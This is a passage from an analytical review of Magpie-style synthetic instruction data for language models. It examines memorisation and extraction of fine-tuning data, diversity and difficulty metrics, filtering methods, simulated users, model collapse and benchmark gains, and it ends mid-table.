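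Another pair above the threshold consists of two lists of equations to solve. The lists have no equation in common, but they share a layout and some odd phrases, such as "Solve this plz" and "Teacher asked me this". Barbero and colleagues count this as memorisation because they define the term to include patterns and templates, which can be as valuable to a competitor as exact wording. The pair does not by itself show that Magpie copies its teacher's data, because a model that had learned the general form of a dataset, and no single example in it, would also produce new equations in the same layout.

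The main control experiment leaves open how much of the output is memorised. It compared 1,000 outputs generated from the template's opening with 1,000 generated from only the start-of-text marker. The average similarity to the nearest training example was 0.892 with the template and 0.857 without it, so the template makes the output more similar to the fine-tuning data. But without the template, a model may write something other than a question, such as part of a web page, which would lower the average whether or not the model had memorised anything. In the table above, the two car-rental problems have a similarity of about 0.89, and they share little beyond subject and style. A typical output is therefore not a copy, and the evidence for copying comes from the outputs most similar to the training data.

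A stronger test would hold out a random part of the dataset before fine-tuning, then compare the outputs with that part and with a retained part of the same size. Only memorisation of particular examples would make the outputs closer to the retained part. Barbero and colleagues did not do this. They also did not sample the OLMo 2 base model with the same template, which would show how many of the matches appeared before fine-tuning.

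There are reasons to think that many were. The researchers also searched in the opposite direction, finding the closest of the million outputs to each training example. Coverage was very uneven. An example was more likely to reappear if the fine-tuning set contained several versions of it, or if similar text had occurred in pre-training or mid-training. OLMo 2's fine-tuning set has exactly as many examples as Tülu 3, a public mixture that *Fixing It in Post* (2025) breaks down by source. Tülu 3 includes FLAN and maths problems that a language model wrote in the voice of invented characters. Both kinds of data were also in OLMo 2's mid-training, where the model was trained to predict the questions.

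Barbero and colleagues present their matches as verbatim memorisation despite a masked loss. For text that occurs in both the mid-training and fine-tuning data, ordinary memorisation during mid-training is a simpler explanation. Their search shows that the model reproduces text from the fine-tuning set, but it cannot show at which stage the model learned it.

### Questions used only in reinforcement learning

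In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a question many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The questions serve only as prompts, so one would expect the model to remember little of them. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work that found minimal evidence of such memorisation.

Barbero and colleagues tested this on Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, which its developers trained from the Qwen2.5 7B base model by reinforcement learning on public maths questions. The opening of its template ends with "This is the problem:", which introduces a question in plain English, unlike Llama 3's bare header. The researchers found several training questions word for word among 100,000 outputs. One was to find the quotient of (3z⁴ − 4z³ + 5z² − 11z + 2)/(2 + 3z). The model then reasoned its way to the correct answer, although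 the training set contains no reasoning.

They also compared the probability of each training question before and after reinforcement learning. Many questions became more probable, some rising from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. This is a better control than any they ran on OLMo 2, because it includes the model's earlier state. However, they did not compare these questions with similar ones from outside the training set, and the training may have made maths questions in general more probable.

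The base model may also have memorised the questions already. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that the related model Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of the questions in the MATH-500 benchmark word for word when given the first 60% of each. Reinforcement learning can increase recall of such memorised data. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) used it to train DeepSeek-V3.1 on facts that included no personal information, and the model's recall of email addresses memorised earlier rose from 0.155 to 0.370.

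Reinforcement learning can also store new material in a model. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that models became much better at recalling false facts they had made up during the training. But those facts were in the models' own answers, which the training rewards, whereas the questions came from outside. So although it is well established that questions from reinforcement learning reappear in samples, it is much less certain that reinforcement learning put them into the model.

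### Training a new model on the extracted data

If sampling recovers much of what is useful in a dataset, a model trained on the samples should perform about as well as one trained on the original. Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model twice, once on the original dataset and once on about 930,000 sampled examples.

| Test | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
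| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| PopQA (facts) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| DROP (reading and calculation) | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The extracted data did about as well or better on six of the eight tests, with only 850 million tokens against 1.3 billion. Some of this agreement is weak evidence about the data, because *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that the base model already scores 0.64 on MMLU and 0.61 on DROP before fine-tuning. Neither dataset seems to have improved those scores, although the test formats may differ. The largest gap is on IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys explicit constraints, such as a length limit. Developers rely on fine-tuning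 to teach this skill. The researchers suspect that their sample contained too few examples of it, which would fit the uneven coverage.

The researchers used a second teacher model, Google's Gemini 2.5, to filter and process the extracted samples. The better score on GSM8K could therefore be due to Gemini's corrections or choice of examples as much as to anything recovered from OLMo 2.

The researchers repeated the exercise with reinforcement learning. They trained the Qwen2.5 7B base model on 57,000 public maths questions, then sampled 100,000 questions from the trained model. They used Gemini 2.5 to discard the faulty ones and trained a fresh copy of the base model on 57,000 of the rest. The two models performed about equally well on four maths benchmarks. The researchers did not train a third model on 57,000 unrelated maths questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the recovered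 questions mattered or whether any reasonable set would have worked as well.

### What passes to the student

Barbero and colleagues conclude that distilling a model is in part an indirect way of training on its original dataset. The evidence supports a limited version of this claim for data sampled from an empty user turn. Some of the sampled questions are close copies of the developer's, and many more follow the developer's templates and subjects. The size of each share is unknown even for OLMo 2, because the count depends on the threshold for a match and no one has subtracted the matches that would also appear with a dataset that is only similar to the original.

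Barbero and colleagues' conclusion is weaker for distillation in general, because most developers send a teacher questions from elsewhere and keep only its responses. Those responses could also repeat training data, and fine-tuning on them does reward exact wording, but Barbero and colleagues did not measure how often responses to outside questions repeat training data.

Magpie needs no seed questions, but the Meta model it samples has already learned from questions that Meta collected, selected and paid for. When a student trained on Magpie data beats one trained on a public dataset, some of the improvement may come from Meta's private choice of prompts. How much is hard to estimate because outsiders cannot search Meta's training data as they can search OLMo 2's.

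The teacher may itself have trained on other models' outputs. GPT-4o wrote some of the maths problems in OLMo 2's training data. If Tülu 3 is OLMo 2's fine-tuning set, that data also includes WildChat conversations in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 gave the answers. A dataset sampled from OLMo 2 can therefore contain problems that GPT-4o wrote, even if its documentation names OLMo 2 as the only teacher. Meta likewise acknowledges that models wrote many of the responses used to fine-tune Llama 3.

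### Sampling newer models

OpenAI released the gpt-oss models in August 2025 without their training data. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, included them in a study of 16 open-weight models from four families. They collected 256,000 outputs without using a chat template. For each output, a model continued one of 36 nearly empty openings, such as "Actually," or a single punctuation mark.

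The model families differed sharply. Programming made up 27.1% of the gpt-oss outputs and mathematics 24.6%, and a judge model rated 68.2% of the programming texts as advanced or expert. One output discusses a problem and tentatively attributes it to the USA Computing Olympiad. Llama models most often wrote fiction and other literary text. Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions, which Kwon and Zou attribute to large amounts of exam material in Qwen's training data. That is a reasonable guess, but they had no training set to search for matches.

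Kwon and Zou left out the chat template because it narrowed the range of outputs. When they placed an opening such as "Let's think step by step." inside a complete user turn, the models usually asked what the user wanted to think about. Magpie avoids this by ending its prompt at the user header, so its samples may have a different mix of subjects from the one Kwon and Zou found.

The mix of topics in a model's outputs is an incomplete guide to what the model has learned. Fewer than 0.2% of the gpt-oss outputs concerned law, the lowest share of any model family, but Kwon and Zou note that these models do not necessarily do worse than the others on legal benchmarks.

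## Diversity, difficulty and quality of the sampled data

A model's sampled requests may be too alike, too easy or too badly worded to make a good dataset, even if few of them copy its training data. The four million pairs in Magpie-Air and Magpie-Pro are too many to read by hand, so Xu and colleagues measured them with embedding models, reward models and ratings by language models. Other researchers have since measured some of the same data with different tools and found weaknesses that the original ratings did not show.

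### Maps and categories

To compare the range of topics, Xu and colleagues drew 10,000 instructions at random from each of Magpie-Pro, Alpaca, Evol-Instruct and UltraChat. They converted each instruction into a vector with the embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2, then used t-SNE to plot the vectors in two dimensions. The Magpie-Pro points covered the whole area occupied by the other three datasets, which the researchers take as a sign that Magpie-Pro spans a broader range of topics.

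The area a dataset covers on such a map is a rough guide to its diversity. t-SNE is designed to keep close neighbours together, and it distorts larger distances to do so. A few outliers can also enlarge the area, so a dataset with 9,900 trivia questions and 100 requests scattered over all other subjects could cover as much of the map as a balanced one. The three comparison datasets are all synthetic, so the map cannot show whether Magpie-Pro covers what people ask.

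Gao and colleagues used average similarity for their long-document data. They drew small samples of queries from each dataset, compared every pair within a sample, and repeated this 30 times. The LongMagpie queries were less alike than those in the other datasets, although some of that variety must come from the web pages placed before each query. Using samples of equal size makes the comparison fair, but small samples rarely reveal repeated queries. If every query in a dataset of 450,000 occurred twice, only about one in ten samples of 300 would contain both copies of any query.

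Llama-3-8B-Instruct assigned each instruction one main task category from a list of 12, such as planning, editing, or coding and debugging. More than half of the instructions in Magpie-Pro were classed as information seeking, followed by creative writing, advice seeking, planning and mathematics. Magpie-Air had a similar distribution, with less creative writing.

Xu and colleagues say that this distribution matches what people ask in practice, but that depends on which people are asking. Creative writing makes up most of WildChat, for example, although that result comes from a different classifier. Magpie-Pro looks more like other datasets built for training assistants. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) applied the same 12 labels to public preference datasets, using the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the labeller. Information seeking was the largest category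 in all four general datasets, at 37% to 51%.

Sorting the data into categories does not measure the variety within each one. A thousand versions of one question about the French Revolution would all count as information seeking, as would a thousand questions about different subjects.

### Distance to the nearest neighbour

Minimum neighbour distance looks for exactly this kind of repetition. For an instruction Iᵢ with embedding e(Iᵢ), it is

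MND(Iᵢ) = min ‖e(Iᵢ) − e(Iⱼ)‖, over all j ≠ i

that is, the distance to the most similar other instruction in the dataset. Two identical instructions have a distance of 0. The average over all instructions serves as a score for the dataset, and a higher average means less repetition.

The average depends on the dataset's size. Suppose each embedding were a single number between 0 and 1, and a dataset began with the first three instructions below and later gained the other three.

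| Instruction | Embedding | Distance among the first three | Distance among all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a haiku about rain | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Explain photosynthesis | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Fix this Python loop | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Write a haiku about snow | 0.2 | – | 0.1 |
| Explain how roots take up water | 0.6 | – | 0.1 |
| Fix this Python function | 0.8 | – | 0.1 |

The average nearest-neighbour distance falls from 0.4 to 0.1, although the larger dataset contains everything in the smaller one. Adding an instruction either gives an existing one a closer nearest neighbour or leaves its distance unchanged. For N points scattered evenly in a space of d dimensions, the average distance shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−1/d), so with ten dimensions a tenfold larger dataset has an average about a fifth lower. A fair comparison therefore requires samples of equal size.

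Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *PiKa* to compare Magpie-Pro with their own dataset, also called PiKa. It has 30,000 pairs, all written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each instruction, the model received a description of a person (a persona), often a specialist in a field such as medicine or engineering, and wrote a demanding request to suit that person. Each persona appears only once. The average neighbour distance was 0.497 for PiKa and 0.598 for Magpie-Pro.

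Magpie-Pro is less repetitive than PiKa by Yin and colleagues' own definition, although they call the two datasets comparably diverse. They do not say how many Magpie-Pro instructions they measured. If they used the 300,000 they trained on, the larger sample lowered Magpie-Pro's average, and its true lead is larger. If they used a sample smaller than PiKa, some of the lead comes from the sample size. They also report 0.497 for both all of PiKa and a subset of 10,000, though the subset's average should be slightly higher.

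Another weakness of neighbour distance is that garbled instructions raise the average, because they resemble nothing else in the dataset. This matters for the trial of sampling settings, in which higher temperature and top-p raised diversity and difficulty but slightly lowered rated quality. The nine settings match nine equal batches of 300,000 in Magpie-Air, so dataset size probably did not distort the result. But some of the extra diversity may be odd wording, and a rater may mistake a confusing request for a difficult one. Since quality fell only slightly, garbled text probably accounts for only part of the change.

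### Difficulty

For each instruction, Xu and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct name what the user wanted and what knowledge the task required, then rate the difficulty from "very easy" to "very hard". The ratings were distributed similarly in Magpie-Air and Magpie-Pro, though Magpie-Pro had some harder instructions.

Yin and colleagues asked larger models to rate difficulty from 1 to 10, where 1 or 2 means elementary knowledge and 7 or 8 means deep expertise.

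| Rater | Magpie-Pro | PiKa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.65 | 7.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.51 | 7.98 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.17 | 6.45 |

The three raters' difficulty scores for Magpie-Pro differ by almost two points, so a single score means little by itself. All three rate PiKa as much harder than Magpie-Pro. The gap is largest with GPT-4o, which generated PiKa, but it exceeds three points with both Gemini models.

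In the paper's examples, "Write a poem about the beauty of the ocean", from Magpie-Pro, scores 2. A score of 7 goes to a PiKa request for an analysis of how sanctions and oil prices affected the Russian economy in 2015, including inflation, consumer prices, a ban on food imports and the risk of a run on the banks. The second task needs more knowledge, but it also has more parts, and the rating prompt counts complexity as well as expertise. Another PiKa request is about the causes, treatment and prevention of eye twitching, and surgery as a last resort. It is long, but a general health website would cover most of it.

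PiKa is therefore harder than Magpie-Pro but also more repetitive, at least by these measures. Both can be true because requests for detailed, many-sided expert analysis share a form whatever their subject, and embeddings capture form as well as subject. Low difficulty is not a fault in every dataset, since many people do ask chatbots for simple things such as poems about the ocean. It is a drawback if the student needs to learn from hard examples. Yin and colleagues report that students trained on PiKa scored higher, but the response generator also differed in that comparison.

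### Who rates the quality

Llama-3-8B-Instruct rated the quality of each instruction from "very poor" to "excellent", based on how clear, specific and coherent it was. It rated most instructions in both datasets "average" or better, and Magpie-Pro scored higher than Magpie-Air.

The rater is the model that generated Magpie-Air, and it belongs to the same family as the model that generated Magpie-Pro. A model may rate its own phrasing as especially clear. To check this, Xu and colleagues also had Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct rate Magpie-Air. Qwen rated quality and difficulty higher than Llama did, and they conclude that the data's quality holds up across raters.

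The check shows that Llama is not the only model that rates Llama's instructions highly. Llama could still favour its own instructions if Qwen rates everything more generously. A better test would have both models rate a second dataset, such as Evol-Instruct. If Llama rated Magpie-Air further above Evol-Instruct than Qwen did, that would be evidence of bias. The check also compares only the overall distributions of ratings, and two models can produce similar distributions while disagreeing about which instructions are poor. Such disagreement matters for filtering, which depends on the rating of each instruction.

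Yin and colleagues had GPT-4o and two Gemini models rate instructions and responses together. GPT-4o gave Magpie-Pro an average of 9.01 out of 10 and PiKa 9.57, a gap of 0.56. The gap was 0.16 with either Gemini model, which would fit GPT-4o rating its own outputs higher. All the averages are above 9, which leaves little room on the scale to separate good data from very good data.

Some of the instructions that Xu and colleagues print as representative have faults that a person would notice. One describes a personnel manager who wants to know whether the salaries of 13 new hires differ from the national average. It gives the figures but contains no question. A capable model can guess the question, so the fault may do little harm in training.

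### Eight metrics and six filters

Users can filter the Magpie datasets by eight metrics. Five are instruction length, response length, task category, rated quality and rated difficulty. Users can remove repeats with a sixth, neighbour distance. The other two use a reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, to score the response.

One of these is the reward itself, r*. Its drawback is that some instructions get high-scoring answers from almost any model. The reward difference corrects for this by subtracting r_base, the reward for an answer from the Llama 3 base model:

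reward difference = r* − r_base

The researchers obtained the base model's answers with URIAL, a method that relies on the prompt alone. If a response scores −3 and the base model's answer scores −8, the difference is positive because the response improves on what the student could write before fine-tuning. A response that scores 2 when the base model's answer scores 3 has a negative difference, even though its reward is higher than the first response's.

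The researchers offer six ready-made filters for Magpie-Pro. All six drop exact repeats, and five keep only the pairs with the longest responses as a last step. The table gives the filters' other conditions and the scores of a Llama 3 8B base model fine-tuned on each selection, with GPT-4 Turbo as the reference model on AlpacaEval 2.

| Filter | Instruction quality | Difficulty | Response score | Keeps longest | Pairs | LC win rate | Win rate | Arena-Hard |
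|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | Any | Any | No | 300,000 | 21.65 | 22.19 | 15.9 |
| 1 | Average or better | Any | Reward above −12 | Yes | 300,000 | 25.08 | 29.47 | 18.9 |
| 2 | Good or better | Easy or harder | Reward above −12 | Yes | 300,000 | 25.15 | 26.50 | 18.9 |
| 3 | Any | Any | Reward above −12 | Yes | 300,000 | 23.90 | 25.21 | 18.3 |
| 4 | Good or better | Easy or harder | Difference above 0 | Yes | 300,000 | 24.20 | 25.33 | 17.9 |
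| 5 | Good or better | Easy or harder | Reward above −12 | No | 338,000 | 24.85 | 25.12 | 18.4 |
| 6 | Any | Half easy, half harder | Reward above −12 | Yes | 200,000 | 23.20 | 28.43 | 17.9 |

Every filter beats the unfiltered data on all three scores, but no single filter is best on all of them. Filter 1 has the highest plain win rate, Filter 2 leads slightly on the length-controlled rate, and the two tie on Arena-Hard. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct replaces GPT-4 Turbo as the reference model, Filters 4 and 6 lead instead. The length-controlled rates are within two points of each other, and the reported standard deviation of the win rates is about 1.3 points. With one training run per filter, most of these differences could be due to chance.

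Filter 3 ignores the ratings of quality and difficulty. It sets a minimum reward, removes repeats and takes the longest responses, yet it achieves about two thirds of the best improvement in the length-controlled rate. The ratings by Llama-3-8B-Instruct therefore seem to add less than the simpler conditions. Length is a dubious criterion because judges tend to prefer long responses, but the experiment does not isolate its effect. Filters 2 and 5 have similar scores, as expected, since they differ only in a length condition that removes just the shortest 11% of the pairs.

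Magpie-Air has one ready-made filter, which also keeps the longest responses. It raised the length-controlled win rate from 21.99 to 22.66 and the plain win rate from 21.65 to 23.99, but lowered the Arena-Hard score from 15.8 to 14.9.

Filtering by reward does little to raise difficulty. Yin and colleagues found that the 30,000 Magpie-Pro pairs scored highest by another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, had an average difficulty of 3.01, compared with 2.65 for the whole dataset. In their preference data, Djuhera and colleagues found that neither prompt quality nor reward was a sufficient filter alone. They combined the two with task categories to build a mixture 30% smaller than the best existing dataset, and models trained on it scored higher on the main benchmarks.

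### How many of the pairs a student needs

Sampling more pairs is easy, but it helps less and less. Students trained on all three million unfiltered Magpie-Air pairs had a length-controlled win rate of 22.96%, against 21.99% for 300,000 pairs, while the plain win rate fell slightly. Magpie-Pro gained more from size, rising from 21.65% with 300,000 pairs to 24.16% with a million, but the best filtered sets of 300,000 pairs did better than that.

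A test on code shows even more redundancy. In *QAQ*, Lei, Ma and colleagues (2026) took a Magpie dataset of coding questions sampled from a Qwen2.5 coding model and removed long examples, leaving about 120,000. They fine-tuned the base model DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on the whole set and on quarters of it chosen in different ways. HumanEval and MBPP are benchmarks of short Python problems, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+ run more tests on each solution.

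| Training data | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole set | 71.95 | 66.46 | 62.43 | 53.17 |
| Random quarter | 72.56 | 65.24 | 63.76 | 53.17 |
| Quarter chosen by IFD | 67.07 | 60.98 | 61.64 | 49.21 |
| Quarter chosen by SCAR | 73.78 | 66.46 | 63.23 | 49.74 |
| Quarter chosen by RDS+ | 70.73 | 64.02 | 69.58 | 57.67 |
| Quarter chosen by QAQ | 71.95 | 65.24 | 68.25 | 56.35 |

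The random quarter roughly matched the whole set, so quadrupling the data brought no visible benefit. The difference on HumanEval is a single problem out of 164. Each result comes from one run, and the developers adjusted the batch size and learning rate to the amount of data in their main experiments, so small differences mean nothing. Not every dataset made without seeds is this redundant. With WarriorCoder, in which several models compete to answer each sampled coding question, training on a random quarter of the data gave a HumanEval score of 73.78, against 78.05 for the whole set.

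Of the selection methods, IFD selects pairs in which the question makes the answer only slightly more predictable, and it did worse than random selection on all four benchmarks. SCAR selects examples with a consistent style. RDS+ selects examples similar to 50 given ones, which in this study came from HumanEval and MBPP, so its lead on MBPP comes partly from selecting examples that resemble the benchmark.

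QAQ asks how well the answer predicts the question. It relies on perplexity (PPL), which is low when a model finds a text predictable, and computes

RMI = log PPL(Q) − log PPL(Q | A)

If a question has a perplexity of 20 alone and 4 given the answer, RMI is log 5, or about 1.6. A value near zero suggests the answer has little to do with the question. In one WarriorCoder pair with a negative value, the question is just "Hi!" and the answer begins with the stray word "compensated". A very high value can also be a bad sign. In another WarriorCoder pair, the question is how to convert a "gritty sulla matrix", which does not exist, and the answer repeats the invented terms before giving generic code.

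To avoid both extremes, Lei and colleagues rank each pair by RMI among questions of similar perplexity, once with a strong model and once with a weak one. They keep the quarter of pairs whose rank under the strong model most exceeds their rank under the weak one. On the Magpie set, training on this quarter beat training on a random quarter by 4.5 points on MBPP and 3.2 on MBPP+, but not on HumanEval. Careful selection can thus help on some tests, but random selection is hard to beat on such redundant data.

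### The gap in reasoning

The clearest gap in coverage is in mathematics. Xu and colleagues tested student models on the GSM8K maths problems and compared them with Meta's own aligned model and with students trained on other public datasets, including Tulu V2 Mix and OpenHermes 2.5, which are mixtures of many existing datasets.

| Training of Llama 3 8B | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Evol-Instruct | 42.9 |
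| Magpie-Pro, filtered | 47.9 |
| ShareGPT | 48.7 |
| WildChat | 48.8 |
| UltraChat | 50.6 |
| Magpie-Air, filtered | 52.2 |
| Tulu V2 Mix | 58.1 |
| Magpie-Pro, filtered, with the supplement | 63.1 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 67.0 |
| Meta's official model | 71.7 |

The 24-point gap between Magpie-Pro and the official model is striking because both start from the same base model, and Magpie-Pro's teacher is a larger model from the official model's family. However, models trained on Magpie data score about as well as those trained on ordinary conversation data from ShareGPT, WildChat or UltraChat.

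Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to the small share of reasoning tasks. Adding their supplement of 150,000 steered instructions raised the GSM8K score to 63.1 and closed almost two thirds of the gap. The enlarged dataset has 50% more pairs, so some of the improvement might come from size alone. But scores on common-sense and factual tests hardly moved or fell slightly, which suggests that the supplement's content made the difference. The model could evidently write useful maths questions, but it wrote too few of them when the prompt didn't mention mathematics.

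Harder questions on other subjects are a poor substitute for data on mathematical and code reasoning. PiKa contains no such data, and a student trained on it scored 52.8, only five points above one trained on Magpie-Pro, even though PiKa's questions were rated much more difficult.

### Simulated users and real ones

User messages written by language models differ from real ones in ways that several recent experiments have measured. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5 predicted the last user message in *WildChat* conversations from the dialogue before it. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) reports that a judge model gave 998 real messages an average score of 4.07 for resembling a user, and GPT-5's versions 2.94. The largest difference was in pacing, or how people spread information over a conversation.

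*TRACER* (2026) lists reasons why simulated users fail to pass as human. When Gemini and Doubao models played the user, the most common reason was a lack of human imperfection, at 94 to 99%. The simulated users rarely made typos, used filler words or left sentences unfinished. They also gave too much information at once.

Simulated customers are also too polite. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), 39.2% of their turns contained an apology or a word such as "please", compared with 19.9% of people's turns. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) also found them uniformly polite. It found them wordier than real customers, whereas *Lost in Simulation* found that both used about the same number of words per turn. Customer-service agents completed 63.6% of their tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who volunteered everything the agent needed to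 know.

All of these experiments ask a model to play a user in a conversation or a given task. Magpie samples an opening message after a bare user header, without asking the model to play anyone. These messages may be more natural, because the model is continuing a text in which a user speaks next rather than imitating a user while acting as an assistant. For example, an Italian question that Xu and colleagues sampled from a Qwen2 model has a typing error, "signidica" for "significa". But none of these experiments compared Magpie's instructions with the first messages of real conversations, which would settle whether Magpie's are more natural.

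Filtering probably makes the data less realistic. The rating prompt reserves "excellent" for requests that contain all the necessary information, and gives lower ratings to those that need clarification. Real requests are often vague or incomplete, so keeping only good instructions removes many cases in which an assistant has to work out what the user means. Magpie data also contain less harmful content than real conversations. A safety classifier found possible harm in less than 1% of the pairs, mostly specialised medical, legal or financial advice. That is far below the share of WildChat messages that other automatic filters flagged as toxic.

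### Sameness and repeated rounds

Aligned models tend to give similar answers to a repeated request, which affects any method that asks them to write instructions. Almost all of PiKa's variety came from the personas in its prompts. When Yin and colleagues removed them, the average neighbour distance in a sample of 10,000 instructions fell from 0.497 to 0.023, so nearly every instruction had a near-duplicate. Average difficulty also fell, from 7.39 to 3.11.

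Magpie's input never changes either, yet Magpie-Pro has an average distance of 0.598. One likely reason is that a model asked to "write a difficult question" repeatedly gives its most probable answer, whereas a model continuing from a user header draws on everything it has learned about what users write, which is far more varied. Magpie's high sampling temperatures also contribute, and the comparison involves different models, so the size of each effect is unknown.

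Instructions could become more alike as models train on those written by earlier models. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied it over five rounds, starting with human-written training data. In each round, the current model wrote new instructions, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini checked and standardised the answers, and the new pairs were added to all the earlier ones. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the whole collection. The table shows average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks. Self-Instruct and few-shot prompting are two simple ways of writing the instructions from examples.

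| Model | At the start | Human data only | With Self-Instruct | With few-shot prompting | With KITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B-Instruct | 71.10 | 71.92 | 71.45 | 71.20 | 72.86 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 59.54 | 60.70 | 60.04 | 59.98 | 61.52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 46.32 | 47.48 | 46.70 | 46.79 | 48.44 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 43.45 | 44.55 | 43.90 | 43.66 | 45.23 |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | 57.22 | 58.45 | 57.56 | 57.65 | 59.19 |

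For all five models, adding five rounds of plainly generated instructions gave a lower average than using the human data alone, though mostly by less than a point. Every average still stayed above the starting point.

The average scores don't show how individual skills changed. Luo and colleagues used a statistical model from educational testing to estimate which skills Llama-3-8B-Instruct had mastered, based on its right and wrong answers to GSM8K problems. After training on the accumulated synthetic data, Llama improved in some areas where it was already strong, such as problems about money, and got worse in weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling. A model that generates its own training problems tends to produce the kinds it can already solve. The estimates are rough because a language model labeled the skills each problem requires and no expert checked the labels.

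Raising the sampling temperature did not solve the problem of sameness. In a separate test on Wikipedia text, the synthetic data were more predictable than human writing at temperatures of both 0.3 and 1.0. When the researchers repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on data sampled at a temperature of 1.0, its perplexity on real text rose with every round.

Their own method, KITE, changes the sampling in another way. It multiplies each token's probability q by a power of its rank r, so that

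new probability ∝ q × r^α

where the most probable token has rank 1. With α = 0.5, three tokens with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 end up at about 0.50, 0.35 and 0.14. KITE also directs the model to write exercises for its weakest skills. Finally, it samples several answers to each new question and keeps the questions on which the answers disagree moderately. Close agreement suggests that the model has nothing to learn from the question, and wide disagreement that the question is beyond it.

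Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 45.2 with the full method and 44.9 without the change to sampling. Without the focus on weak skills, it averaged 43.2, slightly below its score before this training. Choosing what to ask about mattered much more than making the wording less predictable. With KITE, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct kept improving for nine rounds, though the gains shrank.

These experiments apply to Magpie only by analogy, because they did not use an empty user turn or answers written entirely by the model itself. The analogy is closest for the missing maths questions, where telling the model what to write about was also the remedy that worked. Most Magpie datasets involve a single round, from an aligned teacher to a base student, but there are earlier rounds if the teacher itself learned from other models' outputs.

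## How much of the benchmark gain comes from the response generator

Student models trained on Magpie data score higher on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard than those trained on any other public instruction dataset that Xu and colleagues tested. Llama 3 wrote the responses in the Magpie data, while older OpenAI models wrote most of those in the other datasets. The higher scores could therefore come from Magpie's instructions, Llama 3's responses, or both.

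### The main comparison

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3 8B base model on each dataset and tested the resulting students, with GPT-4 Turbo as the reference model on AlpacaEval 2. The table shows some of the results next to the main differences between the datasets. Magpie's tokens per turn are for the full datasets before filtering.

| Training data | Responses written by | Conversations | Turns | Tokens per turn | LC win rate | Win rate | Arena-Hard |
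|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | ChatGPT | 208,000 | 3.2 | 377 | 8.29 | 5.44 | 3.6 |
| Evol-Instruct | ChatGPT | 143,000 | 1 | 473 | 8.52 | 6.25 | 5.1 |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT | 112,000 | 4.8 | 465 | 9.73 | 7.20 | 6.5 |
| Tulu V2 Mix | Several sources | 326,000 | 2.3 | 412 | 9.91 | 7.94 | 5.4 |
| WildChat | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 652,000 | 2.5 | 727 | 14.62 | 10.58 | 8.7 |
| Magpie-Air, filtered | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 300,000 | 1 | 426 | 22.66 | 23.99 | 14.9 |
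| Magpie-Pro, filtered | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 300,000 | 1 | 478 | 25.08 | 29.47 | 18.9 |
| Meta's official 8B model | – | Over 10 million | – | – | 22.92 | 22.57 | 20.6 |

Magpie-Pro beats WildChat, the strongest of the older datasets, by 10.5 points on the length-controlled (LC) win rate. The Magpie students also beat a model trained first on UltraChat and then by DPO on 64,000 preference pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. That model's LC win rate was 18.36.

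The lead disappears on tests that have no judge. Xu and colleagues averaged each student's scores on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics, and got 62.3 for Magpie-Air, 61.6 for Magpie-Pro, 62.3 for WildChat and 62.7 for UltraChat. Magpie data seem to raise a judge's ratings of open-ended answers but have little effect on the student's knowledge.

Dataset size does not explain Magpie's lead. WildChat has more than twice as many conversations as either Magpie set, and GenQA, a synthetic dataset of 6.47 million conversations, gave an LC win rate of only 9.05. Filtering also explains little of the lead, since unfiltered Magpie-Air already scored 21.99.

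Response length explains part of Magpie-Pro's lead over WildChat on the plain win rate. The lead is 18.9 points before correcting for length and 10.5 after. The correction raises the WildChat student's score by four points and lowers the Magpie-Pro student's by more than four, which suggests that the WildChat student writes shorter answers than GPT-4 Turbo and the Magpie-Pro student writes longer ones. The remaining lead could come from the instructions, the response generator or the number of turns.

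### Replacing Llama's responses with Qwen's

To test the effect of the response generator, Xu and colleagues kept the instructions of the filtered Magpie-Air set but had Qwen2-7B-Instruct answer them instead of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They describe the Qwen model as comparable to the Llama model or slightly weaker. The last column of the table below shows how much of Magpie-Air's lead over WildChat disappeared with this change.

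| Measure | WildChat | Magpie-Air, Qwen responses | Magpie-Air, Llama responses | Share of the lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
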